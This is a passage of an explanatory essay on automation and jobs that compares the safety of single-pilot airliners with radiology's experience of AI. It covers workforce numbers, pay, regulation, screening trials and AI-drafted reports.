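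The main hazard is that the lone pilot may fall ill or asleep without anybody noticing. In 80 per cent of the crews in one experiment, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a person at detecting this. A companion paper, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025), cites American records from the 1980s. In 51 cases on scheduled airlines, a pilot became incapacitated and the other landed safely. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases, which led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot.

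The sleeping pilot may not be much help at first. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, about eight times as long as the Air France emergency lasted. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeper may have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake and put on an oxygen mask. Crews in the simulator handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as at other times. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

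A lone pilot also has nobody to check his decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after his colleague returned. Pilots also could not go to the toilet while they were alone.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that having one pilot at the controls is as safe as having two. This does not establish that one pilot is more dangerous. They could not judge how well new systems would support a lone pilot because the manufacturers had not given them the details. EASA accepted the conclusion for present cockpits and shifted its attention to "smart cockpit" technology, such as alertness monitoring. It wants airlines to gain experience with this technology on two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews.

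The American pilots' union, ALPA, opposes having fewer than two pilots in an airliner's cockpit. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* calls two well-trained and rested pilots an airliner's most important safety feature. The union has an obvious interest in the number of pilots, and in 1981 it made a similar case for a third crew member, the flight engineer, after which flying became much safer without one. But the second pilot, unlike the engineer, can fly the aircraft if the first pilot can't, and no one has yet shown that a machine can replace the second pilot in every emergency.

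### How far the parallel with office work goes

Experience with cockpit automation supports the worry that people lose practice when a machine works well. An engineer who approves thousands of sound AI-written reports may be as unprepared for the first dangerous one as the Air France copilots were for false airspeed readings. Aviation also shows that a rule can keep people employed long after machines have taken over most of the work. Airlines can't simply try flying with one pilot, because regulators expect proof of safety first. Most employers of accountants, programmers or translators can cut a team from three people to two without such permission.

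For occupations without that protection, TWA's navigators may be a closer precedent than its pilots. The navigators were experienced, well paid and skilled at a difficult job, but they lost their work when better instruments let another crew member do what remained of it.

Pilots can also maintain their skills more easily than most office workers. A simulator can reproduce an engine fire many times without hurting anyone, and every competing airline has to pay for similar checks. Landing by hand instead of using the autopilot doesn't delay an ordinary flight, whereas the maintenance engineer who works without AI finishes fewer reports. An accounting firm that set aside weeks for unaided work and tested its staff every year would have expenses that its competitors could avoid.

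Pilots also have a stronger reason to stay alert because they would die in the same crash as their passengers, while someone who approves a faulty bridge design or loan decision risks a fine or a career at most. On Air France 447, a warning alerted the crew that the autopilot had disconnected. A lawyer normally has more than the four minutes that crew had, but when a language model gets a contract wrong, it usually still produces a fluent draft, so she has to discover the problem before she can start to solve it.

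The largest difference between autopilots and language models is in what they can do. An autopilot can hold a course, follow a route and land the aircraft, but it does not decide whether a passenger's chest pain justifies a diversion. This division of work has changed slowly, so airlines have kept two pilots for more than 40 years and regulators have had time to study each proposed change before allowing it. Language models are simultaneously improving at drafting, checking and planning, and OpenAI's agents improved a great deal in seven months, less time than a new pilot usually needs to qualify.

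## Radiologists after image-reading AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, would "do better than radiologists" within five years. *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (Smith, 2025) quotes more of the remark, in which Hinton allowed that it might take ten years and added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

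Ten years later, American hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In an interview that July, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He thought he had been wrong by about a factor of three, partly because he had underestimated how conservative doctors are. That correction would put the arrival of this human-in-the-loop model around 2031, though Hinton declined to name a year.

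Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice to stop training radiologists, which was outside Hinton's expertise. Following that advice could have done harm. American hospitals were offering more than a thousand training places a year, so a five-year halt would have left the country with at least 5,000 fewer radiologists, equal to about one in seven of those now working.

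### Numbers, pay and the shortage

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to an economist interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Other counts differ widely. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports a Yale study of practising radiologists, and Imaging Technology News (2024) reports a count of radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. The Association of American Medical Colleges has the lowest figures. Becker's published the association's total for 2021 and later its total for 2024, in *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties*.

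| Who counts as a radiologist | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 2010–2022 | 34,328 | 38,306 | +12% |
| Radiologists enrolled in Medicare | 2014–2023 | 30,723 | 36,024 | +17% |
| Active physicians in "radiology and diagnostic radiology" | 2021–2024 | 27,197 | 28,618 | +5% |

According to the AAMC, the category in the last row shrank by 2.4 per cent between 2016 and 2021 before it rose, so it grew by only about 3 per cent in eight years. It contains thousands fewer people than the other counts and probably leaves out many subspecialists. A reasonable middle estimate is that the number of radiologists grew by ten per cent in a decade. The population grew almost as fast, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022, according to the Yale study.

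The often-quoted average pay of $571,000 in 2025 comes from a survey by Medscape, a medical news site. Only about 177 radiologists took part, according to Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. A larger survey of doctors by Doximity, a professional network, supports this figure with an average of $571,749 for 2024 (Allegretto, 2025). AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports a further rise of 6.6 per cent, which would bring the average to about $609,000.

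The increase is less striking over a longer period. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that average pay was just over 48 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so radiologists' real pay grew by roughly a tenth.

Some of the shortage has little to do with AI. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026, including 1,470 open for more than 60 days. Training places rose by a third between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449, but more radiologists are leaving. Imaging Technology News' *Study Looks at Attrition Rate in Radiology Workforce* (2025) reports that 1.1 per cent left the workforce in 2014 and 2.5 per cent in 2022. In a workforce of 36,000, that increase means about 500 more departures a year, equal to about a third of the 1,449 training places. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* projects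 that the shortage will stay about as bad as it is now until 2055 unless somebody acts. With so few people entering the profession, radiologists would be well paid even if AI did nothing for them.

### Work other than reading scans

The usual explanation for Hinton's mistake is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and reviewing requests. At the Mayo Clinic, Lohr met Theodora Potretzke, who used to measure kidneys largely by hand. Software now measures them instantly, saving her 15 to 30 minutes per examination, but she still makes the diagnosis.

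This explains why the profession survived, but not why it grew. If AI had done all the reading in those three hospitals, they would have needed 36 per cent fewer hours from radiologists, unless the number of scans or the amount of other work had increased.

Many radiologists do little except read images. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that 73 per cent do some of their reading remotely, which gives them less contact with patients and colleagues. Jeff Chang, who co-founded the software company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Over nine hours, that is about three minutes each. Radiologists in such jobs have hardly any other tasks to expand into, and they kept their jobs because AI did not take over the reading.

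### What the early tools could do

For most of the decade, AI could not have taken over reading scans. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) counts 1,041 radiology products among the 1,357 AI devices that American regulators have approved. But most such tools look for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but only a minority of scans.

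The tools also work less well in new places. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may have different equipment or patients. Among models from 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Even a useful detection tool can slow radiologists down. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs a Stanford centre for AI in imaging, says this happens because somebody has to check every mark the tool makes. Earlier software also created extra work for American breast clinics. Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided mammogram reading in 2001, and by 2010 doctors used it for about 74 per cent of mammograms. Yet in one large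 study, the seven clinics that adopted it did 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

The best-supported explanation for the years up to about 2024 is that the tools were weak, but it is also the one that could stop applying as AI improves.

### Where the extra scans came from

Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 per cent, or a little over 3 per cent a year, between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. An older population needs more scans, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave more people insurance to pay for them.

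A rough comparison suggests that neither ageing nor wider insurance coverage explains most of the recent growth in scans. The American College of Radiology's figures project 17 to 25 per cent more scans by 2055, depending on the type, and HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) attributes part of that growth to a larger and older population. The projected growth averages 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year, at most about a fifth of the recent rate, though ageing may add more now than it will later, as the large post-war generation passes through its seventies. Most people who gained insurance under the Act had it by 2016, so wider coverage explains more of the growth before 2018 than after.

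Much of the rest probably came from doctors ordering more scans per patient. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes some of the increase to AI, because it has made imaging faster and cheaper, but AI was hardly widespread enough to be the main cause. According to one 2024 estimate, 48 per cent of radiologists used it at all.

Doctors were already ordering more scans before AI. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and at Vancouver General Hospital radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. Digital systems also halved the median wait for an X-ray report, previously 76 hours, for emergency patients who had gone home. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent, and no radiologist at the Vancouver hospital lost a job. Wider insurance coverage cannot explain the American increase,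 because the figure is per insured person. Demand for scans was evidently elastic then, at least in response to shorter waits.

AI can also directly create demand for radiologists' work. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, describes a study of women whose mammograms looked clear but whom an AI had rated as high risk. Among those who then had an MRI scan, 4.8 in 1,000 developed a cancer that screening had missed or found late, compared with 26.1 in 1,000 of those who did not. If hospitals start giving such women MRI scans, radiologists will have many more scans to read.

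### Rules that require a doctor

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid (the public scheme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration also makes it much harder to win approval for a tool that works without a doctor, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anybody noticed. The maker must prove that the tool rejects any scan it cannot read reliably. Mousa adds that many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. A hospital that let software issue reports without a physician's review could therefore lose both payment and malpractice cover.

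One exception is IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It works without a physician, and its maker promises to compensate clinics for the system's errors if they followed the instructions.

Payment rules affect how much AI hospitals use. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) gives the example of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries. Private insurers began to cover it widely in October 2025, and it received a permanent billing code in January 2026. Its share of claims for the relevant scans rose from 1.9 per cent at the end of 2025 to 7.1 per cent by mid-2026.

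At least one large employer says regulation is protecting radiologists' jobs. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a 2026 conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, as AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports. Both men have a stake in the question, since Katz would save money if he were right and Brunner speaks for the people who would lose their jobs.

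But the rules alone cannot explain why radiologists' numbers grew, since they don't dictate how long a physician must spend on each report. The payment rule doesn't require the physician to be a radiologist either. Other clinicians already interpret more than a quarter of scans for patients in traditional Medicare, though very few CT scans. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries that better AI will tempt hospitals to replace a specialist radiologist with a primary care doctor.

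### Whether radiology is a guide to other professions

Technology executives at Davos and a White House paper on AI discussed radiology in early 2026, and many people now cite the field as proof that AI helps experts instead of replacing them. Critics reply that few other experts have the same legal protection. A patient can't buy a diagnosis directly from the software, a competitor that left out the doctor would not get paid, and a jury might be harsh on a hospital whose software missed a tumour. Limited training places also keep radiologists scarce, so a drop in demand might lower their pay long before it reduced their numbers. A reader who commented on Mousa's article expects software developers, who have no such protection, to fare differently.

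Gans finds the case more informative. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, whose survival shows that the air is safe, although its death could have another cause. Radiologists' work looked especially exposed to AI, so he takes the profession's survival as a good sign for everyone else.

Radiologists' experience is a guide to what will happen in other occupations only if those occupations face similar conditions. Rules protected radiologists, and for most of the decade the tools could not do most of their reading. Where no law requires a person to do the work, the results have been different. Mousa notes that machines make 94 per cent of content-moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram. Translators, whose customers are free to publish raw machine output, have lost pay and jobs. Radiology is therefore a fair guide for other licensed professions whose customers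 want more of the product, such as much of medicine, but a poor guide for most office work.

### The Swedish mammography trial

AI did take over some of the reading in MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that system or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

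The results in the second row come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The rest come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers detected at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
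| Cancers diagnosed between screenings per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interim results had already shown a 44 per cent cut in reading work. Screening 1,000 women without AI takes 2,000 readings, two for each woman, or 400 for every cancer found. With AI, it takes about 1,120 readings, or 175 per cancer. AI had partly replaced the second human reader, so care improved while requiring less expert labour.

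The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by 12 per cent, from 93 to 82, but that could easily be chance. The true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers had set out to show only that AI would not raise the number by more than 20 per cent, and the result just met that standard.

The higher detection rate implies that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms. Finding them sooner may still save lives, since most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, but these results cannot show whether it does.

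Swedish radiologists are unlikely to lose their jobs to AI soon. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that breast radiologists are in short supply and many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram have no second reader to replace. In a Korean study of such a programme, radiologists with AI support found 13.8 per cent more cancers, which improves care but still requires a radiologist to read each mammogram.

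Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, casts doubt on the need for the first reader too. One radiologist with AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 98 per cent as many as the two radiologists, close enough to meet the study's standard. However, screening suits AI unusually well because the reader answers the same question about the same kind of image every time.

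### AI that drafts the whole report

The newest tools interpret a scan and draft a complete report, which the radiologist corrects and signs. They could remove the old limit of one finding per tool. Yesil (2026, *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts*) reports that one such model has received a designation that speeds up FDA review but is not an approval. Older products did less. For example, Rad AI's software writes the report's conclusions from the radiologist's dictation, which the company says saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift.

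Most of the evidence on full draft reports comes from people with a stake in them. Nina Kottler, a radiologist involved in the work, told Hall's publication that drafts had made reporting 20 per cent more efficient for CT scans and about 31 per cent more efficient for X-rays, figures based on eight million reports. Langlotz, at Stanford, also thinks drafts save considerable time and effort, but he gives no measurements.

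In November 2026, the vendor Aidoc released results on errors in reports written with First Read, its investigational drafting tool. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) gives the company's account. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had been written with the tool. They found discrepancies likely to matter to the patient in 2.4 per cent of CT reports written with it and 4.4 per cent of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3 and 4.8 per cent.

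Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and it should be treated as the company's claim until independent researchers repeat it. The tool would look better than it is if the radiologists who used it were more careful or had easier cases. An average can also hide cases in which a radiologist signs a fluent but wrong draft. In the earlier experiments, AI advice helped and harmed radiologists' accuracy by roughly equal amounts.

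Some new radiology practices have organised all their work around AI tools. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that these "AI-native" practices claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. These claims don't establish whether an ordinary hospital would see the same gains.

Faster reading may not raise radiologists' pay for long. Suppose a radiologist earns $10 per X-ray and reads 30 an hour, earning $300 an hour. If she reads 31 per cent faster, she earns about $393. If insurers then cut the fee by 24 per cent, she earns about $300 again but is responsible for 39 reports an hour instead of 30. Such a cut is plausible because Medicare sets its fees partly by how long the work takes. Rula, who directs a research institute that studies radiology payments, says that radiologists are already doing more scans while being paid less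 for each one. Their average income has risen anyway, which suggests that higher volume and competition among employers for scarce staff have made up for the lower fees.

The speed gains reported so far are too small to threaten many jobs soon. If caseloads keep growing at a little over 3 per cent a year, that growth would absorb a 20 per cent gain in about six years and a 31 per cent gain in about eight. It would take about 20 years to absorb the effect of a tool that let each radiologist read twice as many scans, and hospitals could cut staff in the meantime.
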